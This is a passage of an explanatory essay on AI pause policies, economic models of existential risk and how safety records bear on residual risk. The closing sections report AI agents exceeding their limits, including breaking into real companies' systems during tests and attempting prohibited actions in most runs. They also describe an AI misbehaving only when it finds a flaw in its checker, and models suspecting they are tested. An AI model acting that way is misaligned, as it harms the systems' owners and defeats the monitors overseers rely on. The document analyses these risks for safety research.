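| Common rule for all companies | 4.1% | 47% | 91% | 100% |

(The last three columns assume a constant hazard of 0.1% a month after the takeoff period.)

With a constant hazard, none of these policies lowers the total risk. The safer ones are still far better for anyone who cares about the next few generations. Learn-then-replay makes survival to any later date about 3.7 times as likely as full speed does.

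The result is different if the remaining hazard keeps falling. If it starts at 0.1% a month and safety research removes 8.3% of what remains each month, it adds only about 1.2% to the risk over unlimited time. Gan tests two cases in which danger continues after the takeoff period, but the hazard fades at this rate in both, so neither tests a constant hazard. When the danger fades, delay late in the takeoff period becomes more valuable, because the knowledge gained then protects people in all the years that follow.

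A limit on risk per month still lets the total risk grow over time, as a constant hazard does. The AI Futures Project gives an example limit of 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for ten years would run a total risk of about 70%, and three such companies would bring it to 97%. The limit is meant for a short and unusually dangerous period. The AI Futures Project calls it "enormously high" in one sense, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

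A monthly limit guarantees little, even over a short period. Gan's limit of 4.9% a month would allow a risk of up to 77% over 30 months, more than the 75% at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better only because its hazard stays far below the limit most of the time. To limit the total risk, a regulator could cap cumulative hazard, as Gan suggests, or lower the monthly limit over time. A limit that started at 1% and fell by 5% every month would allow a total risk of about 18%, however long development continued.

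### Halting until it is safe

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to stop countries from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can do it safely. Its authors accept that this would give up benefits, end the United States' lead in AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think racing ahead would be worse.

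A pause is meant to postpone the step to superintelligence until its hazard has fallen, so the total risk depends on what people learn during the pause and on whether it holds. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 75% risk, that research lowers this risk by about 5% of its remaining value each year, and that the agreement to pause has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. If developers go ahead only when it collapses, the average risk is 0.75 × 2/(2 + 5), or about 21%. If researchers learn nothing, the risk stays at 75%, even though the pause lasts 50 years on average. The calculation leaves out any state hazard from existing AI, which would continue throughout the pause.

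Researchers might make slow progress without the dangerous systems to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban with no time limit. They also seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, and have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to do it safely. On this view, researchers' ability has to improve during the halt.

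A halt could also reduce the total risk without any research if it lasted forever. It would have to stop everyone capable of taking the step it forbids, including people in later centuries with cheaper and more powerful computers. If the halt had a constant chance of collapsing each year, however small, somebody would eventually take that step.

### Slowing down for a decade

The AI Futures Project published a less drastic proposal in July 2026. In the scenario it recommends, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as capable as top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computers, inspectors check the data centres, and researchers make their work public.

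Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. Co-author Thomas Larsen said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even at that pace, change would be rapid. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

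For this plan to lower the total risk, researchers have to learn enough by 2040 to make the remaining steps much safer. They would have help from expert-level AI, which they would not have under an earlier halt. But the world would spend five years with expert-level AI already in use, so the state hazard has to be low or fall quickly. If the hazard stayed at 1% a month, the risk during the pause would be 45%. If safety research cut the hazard by 8.3% each month, that risk would be about 11%.

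The plan also requires the agreement to last five years, nearly twice as long as the longest agreement in the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, though the designers of a real treaty could make inspections cheaper or combine them with shared safety research.

### A short pause at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is ready to deploy and then pausing briefly. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because people are already dying of disease and old age and it might find cures. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

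In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. Launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years adds up to an expected 42 years.

A second model lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. If some waiting is worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk equals

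(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

A pause should end once another year of waiting would lose more expected life than it saves. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the formula puts that point at a remaining risk of 9.8%. Someone who thinks the risk today is 50% should wait about seven years to reach that level, and someone who thinks it is 75% should wait about nine. A pause chosen this way lowers the risk considerably but isn't meant to bring it close to zero.

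Bostrom expects research to speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many versions of his model, the best pause therefore lasts from a few months to a few years.

This seems to contradict Gan's result that pauses late in the takeoff period do harm. Bostrom and Gan differ on state hazard, the risk a system poses even while its capability stands still. Bostrom treats the danger from superintelligence as a single risk at launch, so a system that researchers hold back for testing adds no hazard. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final model has a state hazard of about 60% a month. Whether a late pause helps therefore depends on whether a company can study such a system without losing control of it.

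Faster research on later models only somewhat strengthens the case for waiting to pause. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff period and that half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9. That pause lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for one that starts immediately. The AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late, when smarter AI can help with safety research.

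Bostrom's figures also hold only if the danger ends at launch. An added 0.1% risk of death every month after launch would cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 79. If that added risk would exist only with superintelligence, the highest acceptable launch risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### Leaks, backlash and permanent bans

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, and most of them would undo one of the conditions above. Development might continue in secret, or move to less careful companies and countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work into the military. In each case the step hazard would remain, but less cautious people would be taking the step.

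Slowing down in one country can have a similar effect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly risk limit lowers the leading country's risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world if the other country keeps racing. The limit slows the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. A pause can lower the total risk only if it covers every developer who could soon take the same step, or ends before the others catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a pause in the United States alone could safely last about a year at most.

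Another danger is that unused computers would accumulate during a pause. If compute doubled every six months during a five-year pause, there would be about 1,000 times as much at the end. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, companies that had paused at the start of the takeoff period would then get through it in about one month instead of 18. In the model, this is an advantage, because it reduces state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. But people would have almost no time to notice and correct mistakes between steps. If that makes each step more dangerous, a pause could raise the total risk. To avoid this, a long pause would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use, or restrict the pace after development resumes. The AI Futures Project's answer in its 2040 scenario is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the computers if the agreement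 fails.

A pause too early could make a later one harder to get. If nothing bad happens, people may decide that the warnings were wrong and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, which is one reason to be cautious about its result favoring early pauses.

Some critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Bostrom suggests that people might keep putting off a launch, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always wants one more minute. A permanent pause would prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, as long as it held. But other dangers would remain, including some that superintelligence might have helped remove, and people would lose the cures that Bostrom hopes for.

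A rule that allowed superintelligence once it met a fixed safety standard could avoid both a permanent ban and a restart on an arbitrary date. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better than a ban in theory, but he also thinks regulators would struggle to write the standard precisely enough.

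## Will a richer and more advanced society drive the risk down far enough?

A richer and more advanced society could drive the risk down far enough to have a chance of lasting forever, because people who already have plenty may give up more for safety. In the most developed economic model of this idea, society has that chance if extra consumption becomes less valuable quickly enough as people get richer. The model also assumes that safety measures can keep up with technology and that governments act on the danger, and critics doubt both assumptions.

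### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is harder. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

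The risk doesn't have to fall forever if the future is finite. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over the next trillion years. Existential security therefore requires either a risk that keeps trending downwards, though it may occasionally rise slightly, or one so low that the total risk stays small until the universe can no longer sustain life.

Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier than it sounds. Founding a good institution or learning how a danger works can lower the risk in many later centuries, so the same effort each century could keep pushing the risk down. The supply of new dangers may also be limited, because people may one day have invented everything possible. Running out of inventions would end the step hazard, but the state hazard of living with all those inventions would remain.

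Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, expects the yearly risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. *Time of perils*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes his seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop dangerous germs. Countries outside a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter that followed. Local production would make supply chains short enough to regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI that shares human goals would block AI with conflicting goals. Advanced technology could also make policies permanent. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

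Most of these would make a particular danger much smaller, but a defense that fails once in a million years still leaves a small risk every year. Only the last aims to keep the risk down permanently, and it requires a police system that never breaks down or turns on the people it protects.

### Faster progress means less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model without policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and is above zero at every level. Each level adds to the cumulative hazard its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. If progress is twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level, so each level adds half as much.

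Stopping at any level therefore creates a hazard floor and makes catastrophe certain. Going back to a safer time doesn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If the world were set back often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

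If progress continues and the cumulative hazard is finite, any speed-up lowers the total risk, even if it brings more dangerous technologies sooner, because the world also leaves them behind sooner. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe remains certain after a temporary speed-up, but a permanent one can make the cumulative hazard finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A rises by 0.01 every year, the hazard follows the slow curve, 1/(100 + t), and catastrophe is certain. If A instead grows by 1% a year, compounded, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37%.

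Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two weaknesses in this argument. The model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. It also assumes that everything that affects the risk speeds up equally, so it doesn't cover a policy that speeds up germ engineering but not vaccine development.

Their own counterexample shows how much the second assumption matters. In that earlier example, safety measures divide the danger by (1 + t)² on a fixed timetable, so speeding up technology alone can cut the chance of permanent survival from 14% to zero. With safety on this timetable, catastrophe is certain if technology grows by any steady percentage a year, however small. Diplomacy may be a real example of safety on its own timetable, since richer countries don't necessarily learn to trust each other any faster.

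### When wealth buys enough safety

In the second model, a planner chooses policy for the whole world and tries to maximize welfare, counting future welfare for less than present welfare. People could consume at most A, but they keep only a share x, so consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, for example by monitoring diseases or by banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

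δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α is above zero, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. The exponent β is greater than α, so people can make the world safer by holding their consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate. Halving x then cuts it to a quarter, so people consume as much as before at half the original hazard. (β is also above 1, which means that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.)

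The last ingredient is γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. The planner's choice then determines how fast the hazard falls:

1. Under the best policy, a small rise in consumption must gain exactly as much as it costs. The gain from a 1% rise is proportional to C^(1−γ). The rise also increases the hazard rate by β%, which costs βδv in the same units, where v is the value of the whole future. So δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).
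2. If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit however rich people become, so v levels off. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/C^(γ−1).
3. Because x = C/A, the hazard rate also equals δ̄C^β/A^(β−α). Setting the two expressions equal shows that if technology grows at a rate g, consumption grows at g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1).
4. The hazard rate therefore falls at a constant percentage rate, g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1). The cumulative hazard is finite, as it is on the fading curve.

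If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future grows in proportion to time and the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow to make survival possible. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard rate levels off above zero. In this model, survival is possible if and only if γ is above 1.

| Curvature of utility, γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Cumulative hazard | Can the world last forever? |
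|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Infinite | No |
| 1 | Falls like 1/t | Infinite | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Finite | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | Finite | Yes |

(Each row assumes that α = 1, β = 2, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts future welfare by 2% a year.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economics literature, so they think the condition probably holds. Technology also has to grow fast enough. If it grew as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage, a world with γ = 1.5 could last forever only if that power were above 5.

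When γ is below 1, growth can bring the catastrophe closer. A world that stopped at a level of technology with a hazard rate of 0.02% a year would last 5,000 years on average. If it kept growing until it reached the 0.5% floor, it would last only about 200 years from then on. Catastrophe is certain either way, so stopping would only delay it, but for a very long time.

### The rise and fall of the risk

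While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more than extra safety, so the planner sets x to 1 and accepts every new danger, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts cutting x, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have proposed for pollution, which may get worse as a country industrializes and better once it is rich.

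They illustrate it with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. It peaks at just under 0.2% around 2050 and then declines, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak because the decline is slow. By 2350, people give up more than 97% of what they could consume but still consume about 16 times as much as now.

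A sudden jump in technology worth ten years of growth would raise the chance of survival slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would cut ten years out of the hazard curve. A lasting rise in the growth rate could also make people more careful before they became any richer, because they would have a better future to lose.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so they don't conclude that governments should leave dangerous technologies alone.

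The model builds on earlier work by Aschenbrenner, who divided the economy into a sector that makes consumer goods, which raise the hazard, and one that makes safety goods, which lower it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that in his model and a related one by the economist Charles Jones, an increasingly wealthy society will "pivot to safety" and accept slower growth. But Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns. Similarly, in the newer model, if β is no greater than α, the world can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

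### When the danger comes from each advance

The models above cover state hazard. To include step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time each advance takes and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, so each advance becomes 2^(ζ−1) times as dangerous. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the cumulative hazard by 41%, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers it by 29%.

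A planner who responds to the danger can change this result. Once people have started making sacrifices for safety, a brief speed-up raises the total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. The speed-up makes the planner more careful, and in this model the same sacrifice protects against any number of experiments at once. That is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that other plausible models would probably produce a different result.

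If step hazard were the only danger, the safest course would be to stop completely, because people would never take the later steps. If there is also state hazard, stopping is eventually fatal. The December 2025 version of the paper covers this combination in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary. If step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, there may be a maximum safe speed, but the safest speed is still above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

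Suppose, for example, that the state hazard is a constant a and the step hazard is bs², where s is the speed of progress. Advancing by one unit of technology takes 1/s years, so it adds a/s + bs to the cumulative hazard. This sum is lowest when the two hazards are equal (a = bs²), which gives the safest speed. If the step hazard is now four times the state hazard, the safest speed is half the present one.

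In their 2025 summary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM concludes that caution should mean steering growth rather than slowing it. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be positive and still lower than today's.

### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" when it first gains the power to destroy itself. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis probably false. In a later version, *High risk, low reward*, he concluded only that it is not well supported.

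He is responding to writers who put existential risk at around 20% a century and also think reducing it is astronomically valuable. He calculates that both can be true only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A later risk of 1% a century would be too high. His more favorable examples use 0.1% and 0.01%, 200 and 2,000 times lower than the writers' 20% estimate for today.

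The risk would also have to stay down. If it fell ten-thousandfold but sometimes returned to its present level, the future would be worth far less. If it kept returning to that level forever, the cumulative hazard would be infinite. Thorstad sees no reason to think that today's weapons are the last destructive technologies, or today's leaders the last reckless ones. It would also be very unusual for a quantity that has recently risen to almost vanish soon and then stay low forever, so he wants a strong argument before he believes that risk will do this. Those who think risk is high now usually point to how destructive new technologies are, which suggests that future technologies will be worse.

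Thorstad finds the available arguments too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. He replies that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting humanity would multiply the number of people their governments protect by at most twenty, so it would make safety at most twenty times as important to those governments.

Another argument is that people will spread to other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 a century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. An engineered disease or a hostile AI that conquered Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be harder to reach, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away.

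Thorstad calls the economic argument probably the best of the three, but he has several objections to Aschenbrenner's first published version. It treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people concerned about existential risk worry about technologies such as AI and engineered germs. More workers and research can't always make the world safer, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth. Finally, real governments don't behave like the planner. Each would like others to pay for the world's safety, and most politicians don't think beyond the next election.

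### How far the replies succeed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their current model is robust to his criticism of the earlier one. It does answer the first objection, because the hazard now rises directly with technology and can still fall fast enough. Defenders of the older version can also reply that knowing how to build a weapon does no harm until somebody builds it. This reply is stronger for nuclear weapons, which need large factories, than for an engineered germ that a small group could make.

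The newer model doesn't answer the objection about dangerous safety technology. It assumes that giving up enough consumption always buys safety.

It also doesn't produce the quick fall in risk that Thorstad asks for. The simulated hazard peaks at about 16% a century and takes more than 1,000 years to fall to 0.1%. More effective safety spending would help only up to a point, because in the long run the hazard can't fall faster than (γ − 1)g. With γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, that limit is 1% a year, so a tenfold fall takes at least 230 years. Growth of 20% a year would reduce that minimum to 23 years.

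But survival doesn't require risk to fall quickly. The simulated world has a 65% chance of lasting forever even though it remains dangerous for centuries. Thorstad's argument against a sudden drop in risk is therefore much weaker when applied to a slow and steady decline.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefits of growth. The damage depends on the kind of failure. Suppose governments counted only a twentieth of what a catastrophe would destroy, as a country with a twentieth of the world's people might. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard would peak about a century later, at around 1.6% a year. It would still fall exponentially after that, so survival would remain possible, but the chance of survival would drop from 65% to about 2%. This suggests that the unity Thorstad considers too weak to end the time of perils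 could still greatly improve the chance of survival.

Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than neglect. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019, Shulman objects that countries, however rich, may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If that fear kept x from falling below some fixed share, the hazard rate would keep rising with A and catastrophe would be certain. Shulman still expects the risk to approach zero, but because of defensive technology and enforceable treaties rather than the caution that comes with wealth.

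Thorstad also leaves out what may be the most important opposing argument, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the remaining dangers. Two of Shulman's seven reasons depend on it. Success would depend on whether people can keep such an AI safe, and for how long.

### Disagreements about facts and about the model

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could in principle measure, such as how quickly extra consumption loses its value, whether existing or new technologies are the greater danger, and how much safety a given sum can buy. For the last, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over ten years, or about 0.06% of the world's consumption, would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That is a relative fall of at least 5%, which implies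 a β of about 87 or more, far above the 2 used in the simulation. The estimate is a judgment, but even if the true fall in risk were fifty times smaller, β would still be above 1, so the first sacrifices for safety would be more effective than later ones.

The other disputes are about the form of the model, so better measurements of γ or of today's hazard rate would not settle them. One is whether safety improves with technology or independently of it. Another is whether to model the world as one planner or as many rivals. The formula also assumes that the hazard falls smoothly once people are rich, which rules out Thorstad's flare-ups.

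The most basic question about the hazard formula is its shape when x is close to zero, meaning that people give up nearly everything they could consume for safety. The long-run result depends on that shape. In the simulation, x is about 2.5% by 2350 and still falling. But the evidence about β comes from a sacrifice of less than a thousandth of consumption, where x is close to 1.

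## Could evidence show that a risk has been removed and not postponed?

A clean record can show that a risk has been low so far, but no record, however long, can show by itself that the risk is zero. We also need a reason from outside the record to think that the risk might be exactly zero. Engineers and doctors have methods for combining such a reason with the record. Published tests of AI agents don't yet provide enough data for these methods, and some AI models now often suspect that they are being tested.

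### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has completed n trials without failing, and the trials are independent, each with the same unknown chance of failure, p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 safe trials, the limit is 0.3%. That gives little assurance about the future, because a system with a 0.3% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through the next 1,000 trials.

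The limit means that a system with a failure rate above 0.3% would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". To calculate the probability that the rate is below 0.3%, an engineer needs a prior, the probabilities she gave to the possible failure rates before she saw any data.

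A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it for a rare traffic situation that engineers re-enact 1,000 times on a test track. If all 1,000 runs went well, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 1,002, by the same formula as for Laplace's urn. After n safe trials, the chance that the next m are safe too is

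(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of no failure in another n trials is about one half. As with the urn, the chance of never failing is zero, because the engineer's uniform prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

Now suppose that she puts a 10% probability on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 90% evenly over rates from 0 to 1. A system that cannot fail is certain to pass 1,000 trials, while one that can fail has, on average, a 1 in 1,001 probability of passing them all. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rate is zero rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,001), or 99%.

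A colleague also gives zero a 10% probability, but puts the other 90% on a failure rate of one in a million. A thousand safe trials are almost as likely at that rate as at zero, so the colleague's probability barely moves from 10%. Raising it to 99% would take about 6.8 million safe trials, or about 6.8 billion if the suspected rate were one in a billion.

| Prior | Chance of 1,000 more safe trials | Chance of a million more | Chance of safety forever |
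|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% on zero, the rest uniform | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 10% on zero, the rest on one in a million | 99.9% | 43% | 10% |
| All on one in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0% |

(Each row assumes a record of 1,000 safe trials.)

The engineer and her colleague agree almost exactly about the next 1,000 trials but completely disagree about whether the system will ever fail. She became 99% confident that the risk is zero because she had assumed that a system with any risk would almost certainly fail often, perhaps one time in two or one time in ten, and the tests easily ruled out such rates. She had already dismissed the lower rates that the tests could not rule out. Before the tests, she would have given 1,000 safe trials a probability of about 10% and her colleague would have given them 99.9%, so the record fits her colleague's assumptions about ten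 times better than hers.

Both also assume a constant failure rate, so neither could predict the end of a safe period like the first 50 years of the postponed curve.

### Software that may have no faults

Software engineers have good reason to take a failure rate of exactly zero seriously. Programs don't wear out, so they fail because of mistakes in their design or code, and a simple enough program may contain none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

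The same paper cites a 2012 analysis by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby of protection systems with two channels, one complicated and sometimes failing, the other so simple that it is "possibly perfect". Littlewood and Rushby multiply the first channel's failure rate by the probability that the second channel has any fault. If both numbers are one in a thousand, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be a mistake, because a difficult situation may make both channels fail at once.

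Given unlimited time, the complicated channel is certain to fail. But the pair can fail only if the simple channel has a fault, so the total risk is at most one in a thousand. Two channels that each had a fixed, positive failure rate would only delay the accident, as would a fixed number of backup copies.

The probability of perfection has to come from how engineers built and checked the software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from aircraft software, which must be so good that nobody expects a failure in operation. Inspections, tests and standards can't measure a failure rate that low, but they can make an assessor more confident that no faults remain. If the probability of that is 0.99, the chance of n safe demands is

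0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − f)^n

where f is the failure rate of the software if it does have a fault. The second term fades as n grows, but the first does not. The paper proposes experiments to find out whether following the standards really justifies such confidence.

Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo found a way to avoid guessing f. An assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults, and the method assumes the failure rates for faulty software that give the worst prediction. An assessor who is 90% confident that there are no faults and has seen 1,000 safe demands can promise at least a 97% chance that the next 1,000 will be safe, a 93% chance for the next 10,000 and a 90% chance of safety forever. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence can promise at least 48% for the next 1,000 and 10% forever, so the method does not support the engineer's jump from 10% to 99%.

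*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends this approach to assessors who can say more about the likely failure rates, and to records that contain failures. As the number of future demands grows, the guaranteed chance of safe operation falls toward the lowest probability that the software is fault-free, given the evidence, if the record has no failures, and toward zero if it has even one.

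Tests that are too alike also limit how confident an assessor can become. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers an assessor who is 70% confident that the reactor system has no faults. After endless clean tests, two explanations remain in the worst case. Either the software is perfect, or it has a fault and the tests were so alike that each one repeated the first. If the assessor gave the second explanation a 5% probability before testing, no number of clean tests could raise her confidence that the software is perfect above about 93%.

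Self-driving cars are harder to assess because their software learns and changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two ways to assess software that has only a short record. One is to put cars on the road in stages, so that few people are at risk early on, and to use each safe stage to predict safety over a limited future period. The other is to count an old version's record towards a new one, assuming the change was an improvement. Neither method is meant to show that the cars will stay safe indefinitely.

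*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that AI systems fail in operation, which rules out a zero failure rate for the systems that have failed. A small checker that watches the AI and can stop it could more plausibly be perfect. But an AI that misbehaved only when it had found a flaw in the checker would violate Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that the two are independent. The one-in-a-million figure would then be wrong, though the total risk would still be no higher than the probability that the checker has a flaw.

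### Cured patients and late relapses

Doctors who claim a cure have to distinguish cured patients from those who have not relapsed yet. In a cure model, the survival curve can look flat because relapses have ended or because they have become rare, and doctors need a long follow-up to tell which.

Suppose one drug cures half the patients, and the other half relapse at a rate of 40% a year. A second drug cures nobody, but it lowers the relapse rate to 1% a year in half its patients, while the other half relapse at a rate of 40% a year. After five years, 57% of the first group and 54% of the second are free of the disease. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. After 30 years, the figures are 50% and 37%.

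Follow-up is long enough when it extends past the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. Doctors can't determine that time from the data alone, because a relapse could always come just after the study ends, so they rely partly on what they know about the disease. They also don't need to show that no patient would ever relapse, since a patient whose cancer would have returned after 90 years will die of something else first.

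The early relapses also help, because they indicate how long the disease usually takes to return. A civilization that has never suffered an irreversible catastrophe has no comparable data. It also has no natural lifespan after which a late catastrophe would stop mattering.

### How often AI agents overstep their limits

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using other software, fail often enough to study. Between May and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded the limits set for them, in some cases by breaking into real companies' systems during tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a common way to measure such events.

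In Bouke's model, an agent makes one attempt after another at a task. Each attempt may end the run in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task within its limits, with probability s.
- It stops safely, for example by telling a person that the task is impossible, with probability g.
- It "escapes", meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside its limits, with probability e.

Otherwise, it tries again. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds a fourth ending, with probability d. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance that any given attempt ends the run is h = s + g + e + d, and the chance that the agent escapes within K attempts is

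(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With unlimited attempts, this becomes e/h, the fraction of endings that are escapes. If s is 5%, g is 4%, e is 1% and there is no monitor, the agent has a 10% chance of ever escaping. Every attempt could end in escape, but one of the other endings usually happens first.

If the task is impossible, s is zero and the chance of escape rises to 20%. If the agent also never gives up, escape is certain. Letting the agent stop safely may therefore prevent an escape, while a limit on attempts only shortens the run.

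A test with a fixed number of attempts can understate the total risk of escape. In Bouke's example, two agents are each as likely to escape as to finish the task, so each has a 50% chance of escaping eventually. On each attempt, the first agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing, while the second has a 10% chance of each. After ten attempts, the first has escaped in 9% of runs and the second in 45%.

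Bouke also treats e as the product of the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed, so halving either one halves e. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%.

Even a tiny chance of escape in each run adds up across many runs. With N independent runs and a chance F of escape in each, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − F)^N. If F is one in 10,000, that is 63% after 10,000 runs and over 99% after 50,000. To keep the overall chance below 1 over unlimited runs, later runs would have to become safer fast enough for their risks to have a finite sum. Bouke warns that the runs may not be independent, since many agents share the same model or surroundings. The overall chance can then be anywhere from F to N × F (or 1, if that is lower).

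An escape in this sense is not usually a catastrophe, and people can often repair the damage. But an agent permanently escaping human control would also count as an escape, so data on escapes could help estimate the risk of that more dangerous outcome.

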